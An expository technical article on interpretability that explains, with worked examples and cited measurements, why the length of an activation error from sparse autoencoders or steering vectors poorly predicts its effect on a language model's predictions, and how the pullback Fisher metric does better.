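# When the size of an activation error predicts its behavioural effect poorly

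## Activation errors and ways to measure their effects

A language model turns a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), computing long vectors of numbers called activations along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, often replace one of these vectors with another, such as an approximation built from parts they can name or a copy they have shifted to change the model's behaviour. They then need to know how much the replacement changes the model's output. The distance between the old and new vectors is the easiest measure to compute, but it predicts this effect poorly because later layers respond strongly to shifts in some directions and hardly at all to shifts in others.

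A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that reconstructs a language model's activations from a dictionary of learned directions. In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, replacing an activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction changes the predicted probabilities, on average, at least twice as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. At some layers, the change is more than four times as large. This gap depends partly on how the random direction is chosen. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used an improved random baseline, and SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful against it. But the two kinds of random vector have different effects at the same length, so length alone doesn't determine the effect. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found only a weak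 correlation between the length of a random shift and the resulting change in how well the model predicted the text.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, starts by looking up a vector for each token of the text. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Inside a layer, the attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP part (a small ordinary neural network) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2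 small, the stream vector has 768 entries, the model has 12 layers, and the vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens.

The coordinates of this vector are somewhat arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotation also preserves the length of an error, but other changes do not. If one ignores layer normalisation (the rescaling step at the start of each layer), as they do for simplicity, one could also stretch the stream tenfold along some axis and adjust the matrices on either side to compensate. Every prediction would stay the same, but an error along that axis would be ten times as long, so nothing in the architecture makes Euclidean length the natural measure of an error's size.

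Researchers use activation patching to find out what a changed activation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one activation with the saved one, let the remaining layers compute from there, and measure how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. They can also replace the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction, or with a shifted copy of the original, and compare the output with that of the unmodified run. The effect can depend on whether they do this at a single token or at all of them, since attention carries a change at one position into the computation at later ones.

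### Where activation errors come from

An activation error is the difference δ = x̂ − x between an original activation x and its replacement x̂. Much of the work that produces such errors rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. For example, moving an activation along one direction would make a text more French, and moving it along another would make the text more polite. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis until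 someone specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. They also report a distinction between being able to measure a concept from the activation with a simple linear classifier (a probe) and being able to change the concept by adding a vector. This distinction matters for activation errors because a direction may carry information that the later layers never use.

SAEs put the hypothesis to work. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these networks, give the standard form:

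h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line maps the activation to a much longer vector h and sets its negative entries to zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is that latent's direction in activation space. The second line adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the activation. In the training loss, the first term penalizes the squared length of the error, the second pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The average number of latents active at once is called L0. It is often between 20 and 200, out of a dictionary of thousands or tens of thousands. Some variants, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

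The reconstruction is never perfect, and the objective doesn't measure how the error affects the rest of the model. Two errors of equal length add the same amount to the reconstruction loss, even if one ruins the model's prediction and the other doesn't change it. The penalty on h also reduces the size of the active latents as well as their number, so they come out too weak, an effect known as shrinkage.

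Steering produces activation errors on purpose. "Error" is an odd word for a deliberate change, but the arithmetic is the same. A steering vector is a vector added to activations to change behaviour in a chosen way. The most common way to build one is to take pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour and one lacking it, and subtract the mean activation of the texts that lack it from the mean activation of those that show it. Contrastive Activation Addition, as described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), multiplies this difference by a coefficient that sets the strength and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) build each concept's vector from 256 such pairs and apply it three quarters of the way through the model.

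Researchers also introduce some errors purely as a test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, shift an activation at an early layer by increasing amounts and measure the effect near the end of the model. They take some directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and draw others uniformly at random. They make a third set by averaging the differences between randomly paired activations, so that these directions share the spread of real activations without representing any concept. An advantage over SAE errors is that the experimenter can choose the direction and size separately.

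### Measuring the size of an error

The simplest measure of an error's size is its Euclidean length, or L2 norm, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since activations themselves vary in length, many papers divide this by ‖x‖. Cosine similarity instead measures the angle between x and x̂, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Errors of the same length can give different cosine similarities. For example, if x has length 10 and the error has length 2, the cosine similarity is about 0.98 when the error is perpendicular to x, but exactly 1 when the SAE has only shrunk x to 80% of its length.

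The usual measure of error over a whole dataset is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Papers compute it differently. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean. Olmo and colleagues divide the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring either. If every activation has squared length 100, the mean activation has squared length 75, and every error has squared length 4, the three definitions give 16%, 4% and 20%.

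A more serious problem with FVU is that it can depend almost entirely on one direction. Many models produce massive activations, extreme values in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, which can place nearly all the variance along a single axis. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) separates the FVU along that axis from the FVU of everything else. If the axis holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it nearly perfectly, the FVU of everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% unexplained outside the dominant direction, roughly 890 times the reported FVU.

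Even a corrected FVU describes only the activations at one layer. It weights an error by how much activations vary in a direction, which may have little to do with how much the output depends on that direction. The Fisher metric, covered in the next section, accounts for that dependence when measuring the length of an error.

### Measuring the effect

KL divergence compares the full next-token distribution before the change, P, with the one after it, Q:

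KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that language models learn to minimise, looks at one token only. It is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "floor", and is given the text "The cat sat on the". An activation error swaps the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" and leaves the probability of "floor" unchanged.

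| Next token | Before (P) | After (Q) | Change in loss if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.1 | +1.79 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| sofa | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.79 |

The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln(1/6), or about 0.90. If the text continues with "floor", the loss is 1.20 both before and after the error, although the model's most likely continuation has changed. If the text continues with "sofa", the damaged model has a lower loss than the original. The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities in P, equals the KL divergence, because KL divergence is the average rise in loss over continuations drawn from the original model's predictions. A real text supplies only one continuation at each point. Over a long text, rises and falls in loss can also cancel, but KL values cannot because they are never negative.

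Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL for comparing full outputs, but note that it also picks up a lot of variation that may not matter. KL treats a shift of probability between two equally sensible synonyms the same way as a shift from a right answer to a wrong one. Loss at least measures the model's predictions against real text.

Papers report the change in loss under several names. Delisle and Tan call the rise in loss after inserting an SAE its splice cost, and *Llama Scope* calls the difference between the losses with and without the SAE Delta LM loss. Olmo and colleagues divide the rise by the original loss. Karvonen and colleagues use loss recovered, (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the original loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place and H₀ the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 12, the rise is 0.2, or 6.7% of the original loss,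 and the loss recovered is 98%, even though perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, rises by 22%. The loss recovered is this high mostly because the comparison is with zeros, which ruin almost any model.

The effect can also be measured before the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the L2 distance between the changed and unchanged residual streams at the second-to-last layer. This measure is smooth and doesn't need a vocabulary, but it is still a Euclidean length, taken at a later layer, and some of that distance may not affect the prediction. They therefore repeated their main test with KL divergence, and the result held.

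Researchers who steer a model want to know whether its behaviour changed as intended, and a large KL value could mean either that it did or that the model was damaged. They therefore score the behaviour itself, for example by the share of generated continuations with a positive tone, or by accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Aparin and Gaintseva also measure perplexity on unrelated encyclopedia text and use a general knowledge test to catch damage elsewhere. These scores can jump or stay flat for reasons that have little to do with the size of the internal change. A multiple-choice answer, for instance, counts as right only once the model rates it above every other option. Even probabilities change unevenly. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit raises a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

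### Adding a vector and rotating an activation

There are two common ways to push an activation toward a direction, and results from one do not carry over to the other without care. The additive way is y = x + cs, where s is a vector of length one and c sets the strength. This changes both the angle of the activation and its length. The norm-preserving way turns x toward the chosen direction by an angle θ and keeps its length fixed:

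y = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u,

where u is the part of s perpendicular to x, rescaled to length one.

Let the activation x again have length 10, and let s be a direction perpendicular to it. Adding 10 units of s turns x by 45° and stretches it to a length of 14.1, which is an error of length 10. Rotating x by the same 45° keeps its length at 10 and gives an error of length 7.7. With addition, the angle of the turn also depends on the starting angle between x and s. If x starts at 60° to s, adding 10 units turns it by 30° and stretches it to 17.3. The same coefficient therefore turns activations at different tokens by different angles. Vu and Nguyen's *Angular Steering* (2025) treats the older methods, addition and ablation, as special cases of rotation once the original length is restored. Addition then covers turns of less than 180°, and ablation, which removes the component along a direction,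 always leaves the activation at 90° to that direction.

The reason to rotate activations is that their angle seems to carry the meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity across seven models and four datasets. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length one did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes trained on length alone did little better than chance. Length still affected the output. When they steered hard toward a fixed angle, letting the activation grow somewhat longer cut perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. Strict norm preservation may therefore be a bad choice for a working system, even though it keeps an experiment clean.

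For small errors, rotation and perpendicular addition are nearly the same. Turning an activation of length 10 by 5° takes an error of length 0.872 by rotation and 0.875 by perpendicular addition.

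## How the Jacobian and Fisher information predict an effect

For small errors, a single matrix predicts the KL divergence caused by an error in any direction. It combines the derivatives of the layers above the error with the probabilities the model currently assigns each token. In *FishBack*, a method for steering models with few side effects, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this matrix the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of distance between predictions back to an earlier layer. Deriving it takes little more than a second-order Taylor expansion.

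### From an activation error to a KL divergence

Let x be an activation, and let r be the output of the last normalisation, which the model turns into logits. The Jacobian J of the layers in between is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of r changes as the j-th entry of x changes. A small error δ in x therefore moves r by about Jδ. In GPT-2 small, J is a 768 by 768 matrix, and its entries depend on the prompt.

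The matrix that produces the logits, known as the unembedding matrix, has one row w_t for each token t, and the logit of that token is w_t · r. The softmax then gives

P(t) = exp(w_t · r − A(r)), with A(r) = ln Σ exp(w_s · r).

The function A makes the probabilities add up to one. If an error moves r to r + Δ, then ln(P(t)/Q(t)) equals A(r + Δ) − A(r) − w_t · Δ. Averaging this over P gives

KL(P‖Q) = A(r + Δ) − A(r) − w̄ · Δ,

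where w̄ = Σ P(t) w_t is the average row under the current prediction. Up to this point everything is exact. The approximation comes from replacing A(r + Δ) with its Taylor expansion. The gradient of A is w̄, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivatives of A form the covariance matrix of the rows,

H = Σ P(t) (w_t − w̄)(w_t − w̄)ᵀ,

which is also the Fisher information of the softmax. What remains is KL ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ, and putting Jδ in place of Δ gives

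KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The error changes each logit by w_t · Δ, and ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of those changes over tokens drawn from the current prediction. The KL divergence is therefore about half that variance, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. Suppose again that the model continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat" (probability 0.6), "floor" (0.3) or "sofa" (0.1). If an error raises only the logit of "sofa", by 0.2, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.0036, so the predicted KL divergence is 0.0018. The exact value is 0.0019. Raising only "mat" by the same amount has a larger effect (0.0048 predicted, 0.0047 exact), because the logit changes then vary more under the model's prediction. Raising all three logits by 0.2 has no effect, because the variance is then zero.

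The factor of one half, and the source of the remaining discrepancy, are easier to see in an exact formula from *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026). In the notation used here it reads

KL(P‖Q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) ΔᵀH(s)Δ ds,

where H(s) is the covariance under the prediction at r + sΔ, a fraction s of the way along the error. Holding H at its starting value leaves the integral of 1 − s, which is ½. The approximation is therefore good as long as the prediction, and with it H, changes little along the way. A second approximation, the replacement of Δ by Jδ, requires the layers in between to be nearly linear over the same range.

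Suppose activations had only two entries and G were diagonal, with values 100 and 0.01. The error (0.1, 0) would have a predicted KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The error (0, 5) is fifty times as long, but its predicted KL is only ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125 nats. The errors with a predicted KL of 0.5 nats form an ellipse that reaches 0.1 from the centre along the first axis and 10 along the second, whereas errors of equal Euclidean length form a circle.

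In real models, the formula works well when the errors are small. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted and measured KL for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula had no fitted constant, yet the measured KL was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000.

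### The first-order term in the loss

KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero in every direction. Cross-entropy loss has no such minimum at δ = 0. If the next token in the text is y, the loss is A(r) − w_y · r. Its gradient is w̄ − w_y with respect to r and g_y = Jᵀ(w̄ − w_y) with respect to the activation x. The leading term in the change of loss is g_y · δ, which is linear in the error, so doubling a small error doubles the change in loss but quadruples the KL divergence. Reversing the error turns a rise in loss into a fall, while the KL divergence stays about the same.

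When the error raises the logit of "sofa" by 0.2, the first-order change in loss is +0.02 if the text continues with "mat" or "floor" and −0.18 if it continues with "sofa". Weighted by the model's probabilities, these changes average to zero. Their squares average to 0.0036, exactly twice the predicted KL. This holds in general. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, writes the matrix at the final layer as an average of outer products of gradients, and carrying this back through J gives

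G = Σ P(y) g_y g_yᵀ.

The predicted KL is half the mean squared first-order change in loss over continuations sampled from the model. Over a long text, the first-order rises and falls in loss cancel to the extent that the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the tokens that actually follow.

Attribution patching, a fast substitute for activation patching, uses only the linear term. It computes the gradient g of a chosen score once, then estimates the effect of each candidate error δ as g · δ. The score can be a loss or the difference between two logits, but not the KL divergence from the unmodified run. The gradient of that divergence is zero at the unmodified run, so the method would predict no effect for any error.

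Picozzi compared the two kinds of estimate in 303 tests on Pythia-410M, a small open model, each of which set one SAE latent to zero. The quadratic formula ranked the resulting KL divergences almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997), while ranking by the latent's activation gave 0.896. Picozzi also measured the share of each change in probability that fell on a set of tokens chosen beforehand. The squared linear effect on those tokens, divided by the predicted KL, had a rank correlation of 0.935 with this share, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching. Attribution patching, which uses a gradient, was still better at predicting the raw size of the effect on the chosen tokens, so G is more suitable for questions about the whole prediction than for questions about one score.

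Differentiating the loss twice with respect to x gives JᵀHJ plus a term that multiplies the second derivatives of the later layers by the gradient of the loss at r. The Gauss–Newton matrix, which comes from optimisation, keeps only JᵀHJ. Since H doesn't depend on which token came next, this matrix equals G for every possible next token. Dropping the second term is an approximation for the loss, but it is exact for the KL at δ = 0 because the gradient in that term is zero there. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions to input tokens, uses this argument to prove that G is the exact Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the KL at δ = 0, although computing G takes only first derivatives of the network.

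### The average direction and the worst one

An error of length ε along a unit vector u has a predicted KL of ½ε²uᵀGu. If u is an isotropic random direction in d dimensions, each coordinate holds on average 1/d of its squared length, and the products of different coordinates average to zero. The mean effect is therefore

ε² tr(G) / (2d),

where the trace tr(G) is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The worst case puts the whole error along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, and gives

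ε² λmax / 2.

Dividing the second by the first gives d · λmax / tr(G). The quantity tr(G)/λmax is one version of effective rank. It would be 20 if G had twenty equal nonzero eigenvalues and the rest were zero. With d = 768 and an effective rank of 20, an error in the worst direction produces about 38 times (768/20) the average KL for errors of the same length. Because KL grows with the square of the length, an error in the worst direction produces that average KL at about a sixth of the length. With an effective rank of 768, all directions would be equally sensitive and length would predict the KL perfectly, at least for small errors. Measured effective ranks are far lower, as the next section reports.

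Real errors are seldom isotropic. If errors have mean zero and covariance matrix C, their average predicted KL is ½ tr(GC), and the formula for isotropic directions is the special case C = ε²I/d. In the example with 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal, isotropic errors of length 0.1 average 0.25 nats. The average falls to 0.05 nats if only a tenth of their squared length lies along the first axis, and rises to 0.45 if nine tenths does. This is why the choice between isotropic and covariance-matched random directions mattered so much in Lee and Heimersheim's comparison.

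An error's length sets an upper limit on its effect. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a change Δ made directly before the unembedding matrix W, the KL divergence is at most ½σ²‖Δ‖², where σ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This bound holds for changes of any size, but it allows for the worst direction, so most errors of a given length will have effects far below it.

### Where the unevenness comes from

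How sensitive the output is to a direction depends partly on the prediction itself. H weights each token's row by its probability, so a direction matters mainly if it separates plausible tokens. When only three tokens have any probability, H has at most two directions with nonzero sensitivity, however large the activation is. With a real vocabulary, the remaining tokens have small but nonzero probabilities, so the directions they add have small but nonzero sensitivities. Zhang notes that vocabulary size doesn't force any direction to have zero effect, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is large enough for all 768 dimensions to matter.

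When the model is confident, its output distribution is also less sensitive to logit changes overall. Raising the logit of "mat" by 0.2 gives a predicted KL of 0.0048 when the probability of "mat" is 0.6, but only 0.0002 when it is 0.99. The same error at two positions in a text can therefore have very different effects, even if the layers between the error and the output transform it identically.

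The rows of the unembedding matrix matter too, since moving the activation in any direction barely changes the relative probability of two plausible tokens whose rows are nearly the same. Picozzi standardised the rows, multiplied each token's probability by the squared distance of its row from the average row, and sorted the results. Across nine models from five families, this list predicted the 8th to 32nd largest eigenvalues of the output Fisher matrix to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23. Probabilities alone predicted the effective number of sensitive directions better than the combined measure did, but including the rows helped predict how quickly sensitivity falls from one direction to the next.

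Some directions have no effect because they raise all logits by the same amount. Others have no effect because of normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales what is left, so its output stays the same, to first order, if an error adds a constant to every entry or stretches the centred vector. An error of fixed length also matters less when the activation is long, because the rescaling shrinks both. Each normalisation step removes two directions from its input, but Wang and colleagues show why these losses don't accumulate with depth. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an error removed from one layer's input still travels along the stream to the next layer. Only the last normalisation, right before the unembedding matrix, has no path around it.

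The layers in between can also make small differences in sensitivity grow. If B is the Jacobian of one layer, the metric before that layer is BᵀG′B, where G′ is the metric after it. Applying this rule repeatedly brings in the Jacobian of every later layer twice. Wang and colleagues bound the result using the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A layer that stretches or shrinks each direction by at most 10% can multiply the condition number by at most (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. Nine such layers could multiply it by as much as 37, or by much less if some layers stretch directions that others shrink. The bound allows sensitivity to become more uneven toward the early layers but doesn't prove that it will.

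### What a change of coordinates does

Stretching the residual stream, as in the argument from Elhage and colleagues, changes the length of an error but not its predicted KL. Suppose we replace every activation x with Sx, where S is any invertible matrix, and undo the change before the next layer. The error becomes Sδ, the Jacobian becomes JS⁻¹, and G becomes S⁻ᵀGS⁻¹. The factors of S cancel in δᵀGδ, so its value stays the same.

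In the two-entry example, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1 changes the error (0.1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 5) to (0, 0.5). Both diagonal entries of G become 1. The predicted effects are still 0.5 and 0.125 nats, but the longer error now has the larger predicted effect, and an error's length is enough to calculate that effect exactly.

In this example, the eigenvalues of G went from 100 and 0.01 to 1 and 1 while the model's behaviour stayed the same. The unevenness of G therefore depends on the coordinates the model happens to use as well as on its behaviour. It measures how poorly Euclidean length matches the effect in those coordinates. That is the right thing to measure for anyone who trains an SAE on squared length or adds a steering vector of fixed length, because they work in the same coordinates. It is a weaker basis for comparing two models or two layers. Zhang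 suggests comparing eigenvalues only after whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the coordinates can differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change the eigenvalues.

Methods that invert G can also make their results depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Some eigenvalues of G are close to zero, so these methods usually first add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which represents Euclidean length in the current coordinates. On 12 prompts, Picozzi changed the coordinates of Pythia-410M's final activation and recomputed a steering direction. The direction matched the original to within one part in a trillion when Picozzi converted the added matrix along with everything else. With a new identity matrix added instead, the median difference was 1.23 times the length of the original direction.

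For small errors, the choice of KL divergence is less arbitrary than it may seem. Reversing the order of P and Q gives the same leading term, and Zhang shows that a broad family of other divergences gives the same quadratic form up to a constant factor. Picozzi also cites Chentsov's theorem that the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to scale, that stays the same when outcomes are split into finer ones in fixed proportions.

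### Computing with G

For GPT-2 small, a researcher can compute all of J and multiply out G. For a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 entries, building J would take thousands of passes through the later layers for every prompt. Most uses of G don't need the full J. Predicting the effect of one error takes only the vector Jδ, a Jacobian-vector product. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) applies the same metric to the embeddings of a prompt, and computes Jδ and the resulting logit changes in a single pass of forward-mode automatic differentiation. The predicted KL is half the variance of those logit changes.

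Finding the most sensitive directions requires multiplying G by whole sets of vectors. Wang and colleagues do this for each vector v in steps:

1. They run the later layers on x + εv and x − εv, with ε = 0.0001, and divide the difference by 2ε to get Jv.
2. They multiply the result by H, using only the 1,000 most probable tokens.
3. They multiply by Jᵀ with one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training.

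The procedure applies G to 70 random vectors, finds an orthogonal basis for the span of the results, and applies G again to the basis vectors, for a total of 140 multiplications. This reduces the problem to a 70 × 70 matrix, from which the procedure keeps the 50 leading directions. It works because G has few large eigenvalues, and repeated multiplication amplifies the directions associated with them. It can't distinguish the many insensitive directions from one another, but they contribute little to the predicted KL.

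Estimating the average over random directions takes even less computation. The mean of uᵀGu over isotropic unit vectors is tr(G)/d, so averaging uᵀGu over a modest sample of random unit vectors and multiplying by d estimates the trace.

Predicting the effect of one particular error this way saves no time, because inserting the error and running the model once gives the exact KL with about the same amount of computation. Cavanagh and colleagues likewise note that the more accurate versions of their distances between prompts take more computation than measuring the actual change. G is more useful for questions about all directions at once, such as which error of a given length would do the most harm, and for training, where an optimiser needs a loss with a simple gradient.

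### Limits of the approximation

The formula describes small errors, and the softmax alone can make it inaccurate for larger ones. If an error raises the logit of "sofa" by 2 instead of 0.2, the formula predicts a KL of 0.18, but the true value is 0.29. For "mat", it predicts 0.48, but the true value is 0.38. The prediction for "sofa" is too low because the variance increases as an unlikely token becomes more likely. "Mat" already had most of the probability, so raising its logit reduces the variance and the prediction is too high.

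Picozzi splits the next term of the expansion, which grows with the cube of the error, into one part for this lopsidedness of the logit changes and another for the curvature of the layers in between. In Pythia-410M, the first part alone differed from a direct estimate of the cubic term by 0.345 on average, and adding the second reduced the difference to 0.018. The test covered only four prompts, but it suggests that the curvature of the layers is the larger problem inside a network. At still larger errors, activation plateaus and thresholds make a local expansion unreliable.

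A direction with a tiny eigenvalue isn't necessarily safe, because the quadratic term is so small that the cubic term may exceed it even for a very short step. Wang and colleagues derive a step length below which the formula is guaranteed to hold, and this length shrinks in proportion to the smallest eigenvalue in the space they consider. With eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, the guarantee covers only very short steps. It's also pessimistic, since in their small synthetic models, steps hundreds of times longer still pointed almost exactly the right way. But that result concerns only the direction of the step, and the predicted KL can be inaccurate even when the direction is right.

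G is also specific to a single activation in a single prompt, and Cavanagh and colleagues show how quickly it can change. They wrote 200 messages to an invented bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by swapping one token for a similar one, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the next-token distribution. These swaps are large errors by the standards of a Taylor expansion. The table gives the average rank correlation within each group of versions.

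| How the distance between two prompts is measured | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one of the two prompts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher metric integrated along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The metric at one prompt predicts the effect better than Euclidean distance does, but most of the improvement comes from evaluating it along the line between the two points. Halfway between two tokens, GPT-2 small is about four times as sensitive as at either end, perhaps because the points in between correspond to no token. In Qwen3-0.6B, ranking the 50 rewordings of a message by the metric at the original message alone gave a correlation of 0.22, no better than Euclidean distance. The correlations were still 0.81 and 0.86 when the Fisher metric was replaced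 with Euclidean distance between the output probabilities, carried back through the Jacobian and integrated along the line. Most of the gain over distance between embeddings therefore comes from accounting for the later layers (J), and little from using the Fisher metric at the output (H).

G covers only the next token, but attention also carries an error into later predictions. To include these, one can compute a matrix JᵀHJ for each later position, using the Jacobian from the error to that position's output, and add the matrices up. This still assumes a fixed text. When the model writes its own continuation, a changed prediction can lead to different tokens, which then change later predictions. Entesari and colleagues study this effect for vectors added right before the unembedding matrix, where attention can't carry them to later positions. They prove that the gradient of the KL over a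 whole response equals the gradient of the summed next-token formula, averaged over responses from the unsteered model, up to terms that grow with the square of the steering vectors' size. For weak steering over a response of fixed length, the tokens can therefore be treated one by one. For strong steering, the neglected terms may be large, and their bounds grow with the number of steered positions.

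## How uneven the measured sensitivities are

GPT-2 small is small enough for researchers to compute G in full, and Wang and colleagues did so at four layers, in 100 contexts per layer. The eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so a small error along the most sensitive direction has over a million times the predicted KL of an equally long error along some of the less sensitive ones. Measurements in larger models also show uneven sensitivities but cover less of the spectrum.

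### The spectrum of G

For effective rank, Wang and colleagues use a version based on entropy:

r_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / tr(G).

The entropy version equals the width of the model if all eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole trace. It gives weak directions more weight than tr(G)/λmax does. If one direction accounted for half of the trace and 100 others shared the rest equally, the entropy version would be 20 and tr(G)/λmax would be 2.

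| Model (width) | Layer | Median effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (768) | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B (4,096) | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% |
| | 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% |
| | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% |

In GPT-2 small, sensitivity becomes more uneven toward the early layers, with the effective rank shrinking sevenfold from layer 11 to layer 3. The bound on the condition number allowed this but didn't guarantee it. Qwen3-8B shows the same trend, but Llama-3-8B shows no steady one. The effective rank also varies a lot between contexts within a layer. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it ranges from 39 to 152 across the middle half of the contexts.

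The same study measured how far G is from the nearest multiple of the identity matrix, which would make Euclidean length a perfect predictor. The relative distance is √(1 − PR/d), where PR, the participation rank, is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². It ranged from 0.978 at layer 9 to 0.996 at layer 3, which correspond to participation ranks of about 33 and 6. Since tr(G)/λmax can't exceed the participation rank, the worst direction in a typical context has at least a hundred times the predicted KL of the average direction at layer 3, and at least twenty times at layer 9.

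Predicted KL varies much less among isotropic random directions than among the eigenvectors, because each random direction mixes all the eigenvectors. Its standard deviation across random directions is roughly √(2/PR) times the mean, which is nearly 60% of the mean at layer 3 and about a quarter at layer 9. An experimenter who tried only random directions would find fairly similar effects at equal length and would miss most of the unevenness.

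The reported condition numbers for GPT-2 small, between 5 × 10⁷ and 10⁸, are harder to interpret than effective rank, which hardly depends on the small eigenvalues. The last normalisation makes at least one eigenvalue of G exactly zero, so the true ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is infinite. Any finite condition number depends on which small eigenvalues the calculation treats as nonzero.

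### Why the 8B figures are less certain

For the two 8B models, Wang and colleagues calculated the effective rank from only the 50 leading directions, so the result can't exceed 50, or 1.2% of the width, whatever the full spectrum looks like. The medians of 3 to 6 are well below that cap, but they exclude any weight outside the 50 directions.

Suppose the effective rank inside the 50 directions is 4.5, and a tenth of the trace lies outside them, spread evenly over the remaining 4,046. The full effective rank would then be about 12, or 0.3% of the width. To reach 2.4%, the lowest figure for GPT-2 small, more than a third of the trace would have to lie outside. That seems unlikely, but the paper doesn't rule it out. It argues that 50 directions are enough because the effective rank is far below 50, but it calculated that effective rank from the same 50 directions. The 70 random vectors that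 the procedure already multiplies by G provide an independent estimate of the trace, which would settle how much lies outside the 50 directions.

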